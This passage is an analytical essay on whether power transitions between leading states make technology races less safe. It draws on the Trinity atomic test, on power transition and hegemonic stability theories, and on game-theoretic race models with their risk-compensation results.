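# Power transitions between leading states and the safety of technology races

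## The question and its terms

Since the 1950s, political scientists have argued about whether shifts in power between leading states cause war. There is a smaller and more recent literature on whether these shifts also cause accidents. A government that expects a rival to overtake it, in general power or in a single technology, has a reason to build and use technology before its engineers properly understand it.

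The first nuclear test is an early example, though less clear than it first appears. The United States exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. Three years earlier Edward Teller, one of the physicists working on the bomb, had asked whether its heat might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that could spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe estimated that the chance was very low, but nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*), so the estimate rested on theory. In an interview, Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" and insisted that calculation had settled the matter before the test (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). But James Conant, a senior science administrator who watched from ten miles away, wrote the next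 day that the flash was so large and lasted so long that his first thought was that the atmosphere had ignited (National Security Archive, *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*).

The United States pressed on with the bomb partly because it feared a rival. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points to American uncertainty about how far Germany had got with its own bomb. By the day of the test, however, Germany had surrendered, and the timing had more to do with the Soviet Union. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) connects the date with the Potsdam conference, where President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin and needed to know whether the bomb worked. According to the Nuclear Museum, Truman had already postponed the conference until mid-July in the hope of knowing by then.

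When one state overtakes another, or fears being overtaken, do both deploy dangerous technology before they know how to use it safely? And do theories of international leadership predict that they will?

### Leading in power and leading in a technology

The *dominant state* is the state with the most overall power, and a *challenger* is a rising state that may overtake it. A *power transition* is the period in which the challenger catches up with and passes the dominant state. *Parity* means rough equality between the two. Researchers often count parity as starting when the challenger has about four fifths of the dominant state's capabilities, so a challenger can be at parity while still clearly weaker. These terms come from power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958. According to E-International Relations' summary, the theory holds that the risk of war is highest when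 a dissatisfied rising state has reached or passed parity.

The *front-runner* is the state ahead in a particular technology, and the *laggard* is the state behind. A front-runner need not be the dominant state. In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in the theory of the atomic bomb, although Britain lacked the wartime industry to produce the material for one. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts how the head of the American uranium committee filed away Britain's main report on the subject without showing it to the committee's scientists. This came to light when a physicist flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

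With these terms it is possible to separate three kinds of shift that writing about technology races often runs together:

- A shift in overall power: the United States supplanted Britain as the dominant state, and did so peacefully, which *Deficiency of Disparity*, a work from Marine Corps University, attributes to American satisfaction with the existing order.
- A shift in one technology: the lead in atomic bomb research passed from Britain to the United States after 1941.
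- A shift in perception only: American and émigré scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and Germany never came close.

The distinction matters because the causes work at different speeds. Overall power usually shifts over decades. A lead in one technology can change hands in a year or two, since a single decision to spend money may be enough. Ord calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the atomic bomb in the last three years of its effort as in the three before. People can also fear a shift when none has happened. German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, yet the belief that they might be ahead hurried the Americans as much as a real German lead could have. Einstein, who had helped bring the possibility of a bomb to President Roosevelt's attention, later said that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans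 would fail (quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues from a 1947 issue of *Newsweek*).

An accident during a scramble for a weapon is not necessarily evidence about power transitions. The two states may have been far from equal in power, or bad intelligence may have prompted the scramble.

### Unsafe deployment

*Unsafe deployment* here means building, testing or using a technology before its makers have reduced its known or knowable hazards as far as they could have with more time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a similar idea, examining when states deploy technologies before learning how to minimise their risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the underlying choice as a *safety-performance trade-off*, in which a state can put its effort into a more capable version, which raises its chance of winning the race, or into a safer one, which lowers the chance of a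 disaster.

Under this definition, whether a deployment is unsafe depends on what the decision-makers could have learned by waiting, not on the outcome. A state can therefore deploy unsafely and still avoid an accident. If a terrible accident happens that nobody could have foreseen even with more time, rivalry is not to blame.

Trinity clearly meets the definition in one respect, the weather, and is debatable in another. Rain would have brought concentrated radioactive debris down on people living near the site, and everyone responsible knew it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that long-range forecasts had predicted good conditions for four days from 17 July, but only about an 80 per cent chance of suitable conditions on the 16th. Thunderstorms arrived overnight, and many of the scientists urged a postponement. Groves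 and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, waited an hour and a half for the rain to pass and then went ahead, although waiting one more day would probably have made the test safer.

The risk of igniting the atmosphere is harder to classify. If Bethe was right that the calculations had settled the question, more time would have added nothing. But a relevant measurement was still missing in 1945. Physicists obtained it only in the 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator for the purpose, and it showed that the danger was even smaller than the theorists had assumed.

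### Own harm and shared disaster

*Own harm* is damage that falls on a state's own workers, soldiers or citizens, and a *shared disaster* is damage that reaches its rival too. Fallout on New Mexico would have been own harm because it would have hurt Americans, while a burning atmosphere would have killed everyone, including the rival whose progress had been the reason for hurrying. Biological weapons research supplies an example of each. Anthrax that escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the influenza strain that spread in 1977 and 1978 also seems likely to have come out of a laboratory, and influenza spreads across borders.

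A simple calculation shows why a government might treat these differently. In the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, winning the race is worth 1 to a state, a shared disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η, where η, or *enmity*, measures how bad the rival's victory would be on a scale where the disaster counts as 1. In a simplified choice with the same payoffs, the state can deploy now or wait. If it deploys now, it wins unless it causes a disaster, which happens with probability *r*. If it waits, there is no risk of disaster, but the rival wins with probability *q*. Deploying now is worth 1 − *r* and waiting is worth 1 − *q*η, so the state gains by hurrying whenever *r* is smaller than *q*η. A higher chance of losing the race and greater enmity both increase the risk of disaster worth accepting.

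Arthur Compton, who oversaw part of the American bomb project, reportedly gave a value for *r*. Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, discusses a published interview in which Compton appeared to say that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe was above three in a million. Bethe later said that the interviewer had misunderstood, although Kent could find no attempt by Compton to correct the account. Taken at face value, the figure implies very low enmity on this scale. If Compton thought that stopping carried a one in ten chance of a German victory, a limit of three in a million would mean that he rated the end of the world about 33,000 times worse than that victory. He also said that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind.

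A government makes the same comparison for own harm, but the harm is much smaller. A few dead technicians or a contaminated valley matter little compared with losing a war, so a government in a hurry may accept a far higher probability of that sort of accident. It still has selfish reasons to be careful, because after an accident it loses trained people and time, it may have to answer to voters, and the rival gains from the delay. None of those reasons depends on what the rival does.

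When a disaster would harm both countries, a state that counts only its own losses will take more risk than the two would choose together, even if it calculates perfectly. Its restraint also protects it less than it seems to, because the rival could cause the same disaster. If Teller had been right, as Ord observes, a secret German test could have burned the atmosphere just as well as an American one, and American caution alone would have protected nobody. But the shared danger also gives each side a direct interest in the other's safety, which it lacks when only the rival's people are at risk.

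The model assumes a disaster that strikes all states equally, but real accidents, like the one at Sverdlovsk, have often hurt mainly the country that caused them. Evidence about one kind of harm therefore does not easily apply to the other. For example, a government that is careless with its own reactor workers might still be very careful to avoid starting a nuclear war.

### Five questions for each case

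The same five questions apply to every technology, from the atomic bomb to artificial intelligence:

1. Who led, and by how much?
2. What precaution was skipped?
3. What document or testimony ties the omission to rivalry?
4. What did the other side do?
5. Did similar accidents happen when no race was on?

Determining who led means establishing both the true gap and the gap decision-makers believed in, since people act on what they believe. The precaution has to be specific and available at the time. Ord names two for the ignition calculation, an independent team of physicists working through the same problem and a "red team" assigned to argue against the test. Wartime secrecy ruled out any external review, so rivalry can weaken safety through secrecy even when nobody is short of time.

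Documents from the time matter because motives are easy to supply afterwards. Groves's own explanations for refusing to postpone Trinity differ somewhat. In the July 1945 memorandum he wrote that a delay might have had "crippling results due to mechanical difficulties" in the test equipment, and did not mention Stalin. In a later account, excerpted as *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb*, he said he was anxious about the schedule partly because of the effect a successful test would have on the ultimatum to Japan. Carr stresses the negotiation with Stalin. All three explanations may be true, but only Carr's concerns a rival for future leadership, and it is a historian's reconstruction. Much stronger evidence would be a case where an official wrote at the time that a safety check must wait because the other side was gaining.

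A state is in a race only if its rival is also trying to build the technology. Ord thinks that signs of the American atomic bomb project slightly sped up the German one, which is a weak form of the spiral that race models describe. If the rival has stopped trying or never started, the state is hurrying out of fear or because of domestic politics, and would lose little by slowing down.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It addresses the common objection that a weapon and a general-purpose technology are too different to compare. Hatz argues that much of this work does not need a close resemblance, because nuclear history supplies concepts, and finding that a policy would fail for AI because of some difference is itself a lesson. Historical cases can show whether and how rivalry has led states to skip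 precautions, but not how likely that is to happen with a different technology.

Accounts of races most often leave out the question about accidents outside races, and without it the other answers prove little. Races tend to occur when a technology is new, and new technologies are dangerous no matter who uses them. Races also increase activity. A country that conducts ten times as many tests will have more accidents even if it takes the same care over each, so the useful figure is accidents per test, per flight or per year of operation.

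Two deaths at Los Alamos illustrate the difficulty of judging how a race affects safety. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin monitored radiation while their colleagues assembled the Trinity bomb, a tense job done to a fixed deadline, and nothing went wrong. Both men died after the war ended, Daghlian two months after the assembly and Slotin in May 1946. Each had been in a criticality accident, in which nuclear material begins an uncontrolled chain reaction and irradiates the people beside it. If either had died in the week before Trinity, the accident would now look like a clear example of a race making work less safe. The timing doesn't show that the race was harmless, because the laboratory may have kept its wartime habits and competition with the Soviet Union was beginning. A better comparison would be a programme that handled the same materials with no rival in view, but such a nuclear weapons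 programme is hard to find.

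## What power transition and hegemonic stability theories predict about safety

Power transition theory explains wars, and hegemonic stability theory explains why countries maintain or fail to maintain common rules on matters such as trade and money. Neither theory was developed to address unsafe technology, so using them to make predictions about safety requires additional premises. If such a prediction fails, the added premises may be wrong rather than the original theory.

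### From uneven growth to haste

Organski and Jacek Kugler developed power transition theory further in *The War Ledger* (1980). The theory starts from the fact that countries grow at different rates, so a challenger can eventually match the dominant state. Gilpin's *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (1988) traces this idea to Thucydides, the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and Sparta's alarm at it.

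The step from there to unsafe deployment takes four premises:

1. States grow at different rates, so a challenger can reach parity with the dominant state.
2. Near parity, a dissatisfied challenger, or a dominant state that fears decline, values an advantage now more than the same advantage later.
3. Deploying a new technology early gives a state such an advantage.
4. Early deployment is less safe than later deployment.

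The first premise comes from Organski's theory, as does the idea of a dissatisfied challenger in the second. The dominant state's fear of decline belongs more to the related literature on preventive war. The third and fourth premises are additions.

A *preventive war* is an attack that a state makes now because it expects to be relatively weaker later. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy distinguishes this from pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it thinks its enemy is about to. He hypothesizes that the preventive motive grows with the speed of decline that leaders expect, how far behind they expect to end up, the likelihood of a later war, and their chance of winning now with acceptable losses. Most of this also applies to a hurried test or launch. The last factor changes, because a government considering early deployment has to ask whether the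 device will work and whom it might hurt.

Gilpin places the turning point before the Peloponnesian War at when the Spartans began to believe that time was against them. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked by then, but Gilpin considers this irrelevant because the Spartans thought it had not. He also admits that the theory cannot easily handle perceptions, which is a problem in this case because a perception led Sparta to go to war.

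A single technology can create a motive for preventive war without any shift in overall power. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, some American strategists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell advocated war against the Soviet Union before it had usable nuclear weapons (The American Interest, 2018). The United States was much richer than the Soviet Union, but they feared it would lose its nuclear advantage.

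The second premise is weaker for a challenger. A state growing faster than its rival usually does better by waiting, because it will be stronger next year. It has reason to hurry only if it thinks its rise is about to stall or the dominant state is about to stop it.

Timing is also a problem, because power transitions are slow compared with safety checks. Suppose a challenger climbs from 60 to 80 per cent of the dominant state's capabilities over twenty years, or one percentage point a year. During a three-month safety check, the dominant state's lead would shrink by a quarter of a point, and no sensible government would skip the check to avoid that. Three months matters when a rival might finish the same technology in that time.

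A power transition can still affect safety indirectly. A state gains by hurrying if the risk of disaster is smaller than *q*η, where *q* is the rival's chance of winning and η is enmity. Losing to a country that is about to overtake you in everything else is worse than losing to a minor one, so a transition can plausibly raise η. It affects *q* much less, because *q* depends on how close the rival is to a working device. If this is right, a shift in overall power makes governments willing to run bigger risks, but they have a reason to run them only if the technology race is also close.

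### When it pays to act now

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow used a mathematical model to work out when two states would fight during a shift in power. *War and Power*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, goes through the model step by step.

The shift in power runs from time −1 to time 1, and the two states are equal at time 0. They dispute something divisible, such as territory. If the declining state gives in to a demand from the rising state, it will have to keep giving in, on worse terms as its strength falls. If it fights, it suffers losses *C*, but the outcome of the war stands for the rest of the period.

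Take a declining state that is neutral about risk. In the version of the model in *War and Power*, a war at time *t* gives it an expected share of 1/2 − γ*t*/6, where γ is the speed of the shift. Fighting holds its share at that level. Conceding lets the share slide, and by the end the loss from sliding adds up to γ(1 − *t*)²/12. The state therefore prefers to fight as long as

γ(1 − *t*)²/12 > *C*

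Suppose γ is 0.6 and the cost of war, *C*, is 0.05, on a scale where holding the whole territory for half the transition is worth 1. The declining state will then resist demands until equality and concede afterwards. It never resists if *C* is four times as large, and it resists until halfway between equality and the end of the shift if *C* is a quarter as large.

Parity has no special significance in this model, because the point at which the declining state stops resisting depends on how damaging war would be and how fast power is shifting. Kim and Morrow make a similar point about demands for change: a predictable shift should have the same effect whether it brings the rising state to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of the declining state's capabilities. In a technology race, a dominant state could therefore have good reason to hurry long before its challenger catches up, or no good reason even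 when the two are level.

The model also shows that much depends on the third premise, that early deployment brings an advantage. In the model, fighting now is worthwhile because a war fixes the division of the territory. A new technology brings no lasting advantage if the rival copies it two years later, and a successful test may even help the rival by proving that the technology is possible. Early deployment can serve the purpose of a preventive war only if the lead it brings is decisive or lasts a long time. Race models deal with the case of a decisive lead.

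Gilpin's account of Greece also suggests that a state gains power from a new technology only if it adapts its society to use it. Naval power and commerce favoured Athens because the Athenians had changed their society to exploit them. Sparta relied on slave labour and feared a slave revolt, and its rulers would not or could not make the same changes. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding develops this distinction between having a technology first and gaining power from it in his theory of diffusion.

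Kim and Morrow conclude that changes in what each side can expect to win do not by themselves give a reason for war. Their results come from how the two sides evaluate risk. For the typical values they tried, a rising state was more willing to fight if it tolerated more risk, if it was more dissatisfied with what it had, and if war would do little damage. Slower growth in its power also made it more willing to fight, which fits the argument that a fast-growing challenger can wait.

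The effect of risk attitude on the declining state is uncertain. Under Kim and Morrow's formula, a risk-averse declining state generally keeps resisting until later in the transition. *War and Power* uses a different formula for the same preferences and finds that, except at the extremes, a risk-seeking state resists until later. The notes give a reason for preferring the second formula, then a counterexample to that reason, and do not settle the question. The model therefore does not predict whether cautious or bold leaders of a dominant state are more likely to act early. New technology makes the question even harder, because an untested device is itself a gamble, and a cautious leader may fear both the rival's rise and the device's failure.

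Kim and Morrow also doubt that a shift everyone can see coming should lead to a major war. They argue that the declining state ought to make gradual concessions as its rival rises, so that grievances never build up, and that no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. On their account, power transitions set off small wars, which grow into big ones when other powers join in, as happened after Austria declared war on Serbia in 1914. If the same reasoning holds for technology, two governments that both foresee a shift could agree to limit what they build, and haste should be worst where programmes are secret or progress comes in jumps. I would not rely too heavily on such agreements, though, because a state that expects to be stronger next year has trouble promising to keep to this year's terms.

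Gilpin's theory also offers an argument for extra care near parity. He holds that when power is shifting, an untoward event or diplomatic crisis can start a war that a stable system would have avoided. A serious accident with a new weapon could be such an event, so leaders who accept the theory should fear accidents more during a transition than before it.

A worried government has options besides hurrying. Kim and Morrow note that declining powers tend to form alliances, which can delay the transition. A dominant state can also spend more, make concessions, or try to slow its rival. Some of these responses give a government time that it could use to make its technology safer.

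### The record of transitions

The best-known figures on transitions come from Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017). Allison counted sixteen cases in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. Defense Priorities, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, cites a chapter in a volume by Richard Ned Lebow and Barry Strauss that rejects the usual account of the war between Athens and Sparta on the grounds that Athenian power was not growing. Gilpin would answer that Spartan beliefs were what counted, but then the classic example of a power transition is an example of a feared transition rather than an actual one.

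Allison's choice of cases raises more problems. He includes the United States and Japan in 1941, although Japan's economy was far too small for parity by the four-fifths standard. He also counts the Second World War twice, once for Japan and once for Germany, so the twelve wars are not independent of each other. Finally, he does not compare his cases with how often great powers fought when neither was catching up with the other, so we cannot tell whether twelve wars in sixteen cases is unusually high.

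Lebow and Valentino (2009) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Lost in transition*. They found that power transitions are remarkably rare, that most have been peaceful, and that they result from wars more often than they cause them. They disagree with Allison partly because he includes challengers that threatened to overtake the leading state but never did. If Lebow and Valentino are right about the order of events, that also matters for safety, because a crash weapons programme in wartime would come before the shift in power, and its haste would be due to the war.

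In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow argues from his data on wars since 1648 that rising and dominant powers have gone to war for standing far more often than for security or material interest. A government that cares about standing has a reason to be first with an impressive technology even if no rival is about to overtake it.

DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, judged power transition theory more favorably, using the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who asked whether changes to a theory lead to new predictions or only protect it from old failures. They found that the research had generally made progress, but saw signs of degeneration in its treatment of when wars start, who starts them and what mechanism connects them to shifts in power. A prediction about unsafe deployment also needs a time, an actor and a mechanism. Gilpin concedes that his theory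 cannot forecast when a war will start or who will start it, and compares it to the theory of evolution, which he thinks explains the past without making testable predictions.

The type of government may matter as well. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (*World Politics*, 1992) found that declining authoritarian leaders had preferred preventive war, while no democracy had ever started one. Democracies may be less restrained about technology, because a war needs public support, or at least public knowledge, while a government can run a hazardous test in secret.

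Duan argues in *Power transition in process* (2025) that established powers find it hard to identify a challenger accurately, partly because a rising state may accommodate them to avoid early hostility. If so, a technology race may involve little haste for most of a transition, then become much more hurried once the dominant state recognizes its challenger, perhaps after the challenger achieves a visible technical success.

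### Who pays for common safety rules

Hegemonic stability theory leads to a different worry, that nobody will set and uphold the rules. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that a stable world economy is a *public good*, something that benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. Small and medium-sized countries will be tempted to let others pay, so the world gets too little of it. Only a *hegemon*, a dominant state strong enough to set and uphold rules for others, has both the power and the motive to provide it alone. *Hegemonic stability theory*, an empirical assessment of the theory, quotes Kindleberger as saying that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". It also notes that Gilpin and another political scientist, Stephen Krasner, accept this argument but put more emphasis on how economic dealings affect state power.

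Suppose the public good is a safety regime, such as a common standard for a dangerous technology with inspectors to check compliance. It costs 10 to run and prevents harm worth 30 across the world. A state that receives half the benefit gains 15, so it comes out 5 ahead even if it pays for everything. If its share falls to 30 per cent, it gains only 9 and stops paying, and the world loses a regime worth three times its cost. In this example, a state will pay alone only if it receives more than a third of the benefit.

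But if a second state receives 25 per cent of the benefit, it gains 7.5, and the two together gain 16.5, which is more than the cost. If they pay 5 each, the first state comes out 4 ahead and the second 2.5. Both have a reason to make a deal, because the full cost is more than either state's benefit and so neither can count on the other to pay alone.

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, defends this possibility. A few strong states can replace a hegemon if they deal with each other repeatedly, can monitor each other, and each make their cooperation depend on the others'. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argues that a hegemon's decline may even leave the world better off, with a fairer distribution. The example can be extended to show how. Suppose stricter inspections would cost another 10 and prevent another 19 of harm. A hegemon that receives half the benefit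 gains only 9.5, so it will not pay for them alone. The two later states together gain 10.45, more than the cost, so they can do better than the hegemon did if they manage to agree. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, support Snidal's conclusion but consider his argument unsound and offer a different model. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replies that the theory's critics overstate their case.

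The example also implicitly assumes that the total benefit stays at 30. Relative decline often happens because other countries grow, in which case the dominant state still has as much to lose from a disaster as before. If its own benefit stays at 15 while everyone else's rises from 15 to 35, its share falls to 30 per cent, but it still gains 15 from a regime that costs 10. It should keep paying unless the cost has also risen or it has come to resent paying for a rival's safety.

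Not every safety measure is a public good. A country that makes its reactors safer for its own workers gets nearly all of the benefit, so it doesn't need a hegemon to persuade it. Hegemonic stability theory applies best to disasters that would affect many countries. Even when preventing such disasters, members of a regime can keep some benefits to themselves. Keohane gives the example of the International Energy Agency. Only members are entitled to oil under its emergency sharing scheme, although its efforts to deter an embargo may help everyone. A safety regime could likewise restrict technical help or accident data to members, which would give outsiders a reason to join and contribute.

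Hegemonic stability theory also has what Snidal calls a coercive strand, in which the hegemon forces others to follow rules that may mainly benefit itself. Similarly, the front-runner in a technology race might propose a safety standard that also keeps laggards behind, and the laggards might refuse it for that reason even if it would make them safer.

The evidence from international monetary systems is mixed. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, compared the British-led gold standard before 1914, the troubled years between the world wars, and the American-led Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates after 1944. The theory helped explain why the gold standard and the early Bretton Woods system ran fairly smoothly, but much of the evidence did not fit, notably the central role of negotiation even when one country was dominant. Lebow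 and Valentino go further and argue that no state has been able to order the international system to suit itself for long at the expense of the other major powers.

Keohane argues that states can maintain a regime in conditions where they could not have created it. If that holds for safety, the dominant state's decline should do little damage to existing rules. The danger would be greatest for a technology that arrives after the dominant state has become too weak to write new rules and before states have learned to write them together.

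### Haste, missing rules and restraint

Balance-of-power theory predicts that roughly equal states will restrain each other, since neither can count on an easy victory. Extended to technology, it suggests that parity should make states more careful, whereas power transition theory suggests the opposite.

| Theory | When safety should be worst | What goes wrong | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
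| Power transition | Near parity | States deploy too early | Equal haste between states far apart in power |
| Hegemonic stability | While the dominant state declines | Nobody sets or enforces common rules | Several states create strong rules without a hegemon |
| Balance of power | When one state is far ahead | The stronger state takes risks without fear of a response | Haste peaks at parity |

Eichengreen's model of two countries shows how equality could protect a common rule. The rule is a fixed exchange rate, which a country breaks by devaluing its currency to win sales from the other. Suppose each breach gains the country that commits it 4 units and does 10 units of damage, which the two countries bear in proportion to their size. Two equal countries would each lose 5 from their own breach, so neither breaks the rule. A country with a fifth of the total size would lose only 2 and gain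 4, so it breaks the rule. Its larger neighbour could win back the 4 by devaluing too, but would suffer another 8 in damage, so it lets the breach pass.

If the gain from a breach is 6, equal countries still keep the rule, but for a different reason. Each knows the other would now respond to a breach with its own, leaving both 10 worse off with nothing gained, so neither breaks the rule first. A shared safety standard might work the same way if breaking it brought a competitive advantage and the damage fell on everyone. The comparison fails if a country can break the standard secretly, because the others would not know to retaliate.

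States that are restrained about going to war may still build weapons without restraint. Gilpin credits nuclear deterrence with making the avoidance of total war a central concern of statesmen, yet he observes that states were arming as never before. Each superpower feared that the other would make a technological breakthrough, and he cites the hopes and anxieties over the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence plan of the 1980s. Two equal states may therefore be careless in how they build and test weapons even if they take care not to attack each other.

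A dominant state's decline often coincides with a challenger's approach to parity, so a single episode of haste without rules can fit both power transition theory and hegemonic stability theory. Their predictions differ when a dominant state loses ground to several middling powers and no single challenger approaches parity. Hegemonic stability theory would still predict a lack of safety rules, while power transition theory gives no reason to expect unusual haste. Conversely, two states near parity could hurry while both still follow a safety rule that predates the challenger's rise.

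## How the gap between front-runner and laggard changes risk

A power transition may make a government more afraid of losing a technology race, but whether hurrying would help depends on how far ahead or behind it is in that technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, describes a race in which a laggard some way behind can be more dangerous than a rival that has drawn level. Some mathematical models of races instead support the intuitive view that the danger peaks when two rivals are level.

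### Three levels of knowledge

In the model, two states compete to be first to deploy a technology that would bring a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which its rival can see. In every period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more capable than its knowledge allows. A state at level 2 can therefore wait, deploy its most capable version, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. If a period ends without a victory or a disaster, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level before the next period.

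A state that deploys the technology may win the race, cause a disaster that harms both sides, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race goes on. More capable versions are more likely to win. The risk of disaster depends on the distance between what a state knows and what it deploys, so a state's most capable version is riskier than the version one level below. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

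A disaster is worth −1 to both states, victory 0, and defeat −*e*, where *e* is enmity, on the same scale as η earlier. Because *e* lies between 0 and 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. Waiting helps in this model because knowledge makes a given version safer, but it also gives the rival time to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high even between states that do not hate each other, if the technology would greatly shift the balance of power. Even bitter rivals would not risk much over a slightly better fighter jet, because it would barely change that balance.

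### When a laggard gains by rushing

A simplified race with one decision and invented numbers illustrates the effect of the gap. Suppose a laggard loses with probability 0.8 if it waits. If it rushes, it causes a disaster with probability 0.3, wins with probability 0.4 and loses with probability 0.3. Waiting is worth −0.8*e* and rushing is worth −0.3 − 0.3*e*, so the laggard rushes if *e* is greater than 0.6. The table compares this laggard with one further behind and with a state level with its rival.

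| Position | Chance of defeat if it waits | Disaster, victory and defeat if it rushes | Enmity above which it rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some way behind | 0.8 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Far behind | 0.95 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | About 0.86 |
| Level | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 1, so it never rushes |

In each case, the threshold is the chance of disaster divided by the amount by which rushing cuts the chance of defeat. Rushing cuts the chance of defeat by 0.5 for the state some way behind, but by only 0.35 for the state far behind, whose crude version seldom works, and 0.3 for the level state, which would have an even chance without rushing. The earlier rule, that a state gains by rushing when *r* is smaller than *q*η, applies when a rushed attempt always wins unless it causes a disaster. If attempts can also fail, the reduction in the chance of defeat replaces *q*.

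If a power transition raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.7, the laggard some way behind would switch from waiting to rushing, while the other two states would still wait. The same rise in enmity could therefore be harmless in one technology race and dangerous in another.

A state may also hurry because it fears that its rival will be careless. Suppose that if the laggard some way behind waits, the front-runner has a 0.1 chance of causing a disaster, and the laggard has a 0.7 chance of losing and a 0.2 chance of winning. Waiting is now worth −0.1 − 0.7*e*, and the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5. A front-runner facing a reckless laggard has a similar motive to hurry, since winning early would end the race before the laggard could do any damage.

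That motive disappears if an accident would hurt only the country that caused it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that their main results still held, because countries could still gain by taking risks to be first. They mention the aviation accidents that killed more than 15,000 people on American soil during the Second World War, as the US military rapidly changed its aircraft. That total does not separate the effect of haste from that of flying far more often.

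In the full model, the outcome depends on enmity, *e*, multiplied by *p*, the probability that an attempt with the most basic version settles the race, whether by victory or disaster. If two rivals are both at knowledge level 2 and both wait, each has an even chance of winning and so expects to lose *e*/2. An attempt with the basic version carries only a small risk of disaster, δ, because both states understand that version well. The attempt is worth making when *pe*/2 is greater than δ, or when *pe* is greater than 2δ.

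When *pe* is below 2δ, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, so there is no risk, regardless of the gap. When *pe* is somewhat higher, level rivals deploy the basic version but a laggard still waits, so the race becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up. Once *pe* passes a higher threshold, the laggard also deploys, using a version it barely understands, so the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. The proof applies only when the basic version is fairly safe for a state at level 2, the most capable version is moderately risky, and technical progress is either slow or fast. Numerical calculations gave a similar pattern over a wider range of conditions.

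In theory, outside countries could make a race safer either by helping a dangerous laggard catch up or by helping the front-runner pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn against making this a general rule and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. I think the warning is justified, because helping a laggard only partly catch up could make the race more dangerous. In the table, moving from far behind to some way behind lowers the threshold for rushing from 0.86 to 0.6.

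A front-runner could also persuade a laggard to give up one kind of technology by offering to share other discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a pact. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between front-runner and laggard falls within a certain range.

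### How safer technology can raise the risk

*Risk compensation* is the tendency to take more risks when each risky act becomes less dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe illustrate it with a front-runner at level 2, a laggard at level 1 and enmity of 0.3. A state at level 2 runs a 5 per cent risk of disaster if it deploys the basic version. They then vary the risk of deploying the most capable version a state can build.

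If that risk is above about 20 per cent, both states wait while there is a gap, and deploy only the basic version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the front-runner deploys the basic version and the laggard waits, but both deploy their most capable versions if the laggard catches up. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy their most capable versions straight away.

With the paper's other settings, the model gives a total chance of disaster of just under 4 per cent when the most capable version carries a risk above 20 per cent. The total jumps to nearly 10 per cent when that risk is just below 20 per cent, and to about 18 per cent when it is just below 17. Engineers who cut the risk of the most capable version from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore more than quadruple the chance that the race ended in disaster.

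Further improvements would help, but the total would still be just over 5 per cent even if the most capable version became almost as safe as the basic one. The race is safer when both states wait because the front-runner more often than not masters the technology before the laggard catches up, and can then win without risk.

These figures are best cases, because a race of this kind can have several equilibria (patterns of behaviour that neither state would gain by abandoning alone) and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe always select the safest. Real rivals might not settle on the cautious pattern even when it is available, in which case making the technology safer would do less harm than the example suggests. The sudden jumps also arise partly because the model has few knowledge levels and versions.

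Hostile states may already be willing to use the most capable version of a technology, in which case making it safer simply reduces the danger. Risk compensation is a bigger problem when states are still holding back. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have avoided partly for fear of terrible mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability might persuade governments to deploy them while serious risks remained. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes do more good by making a less powerful version safer, or by waiting to share safety research until it can reduce the risk substantially.

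### Why other models make close races dangerous

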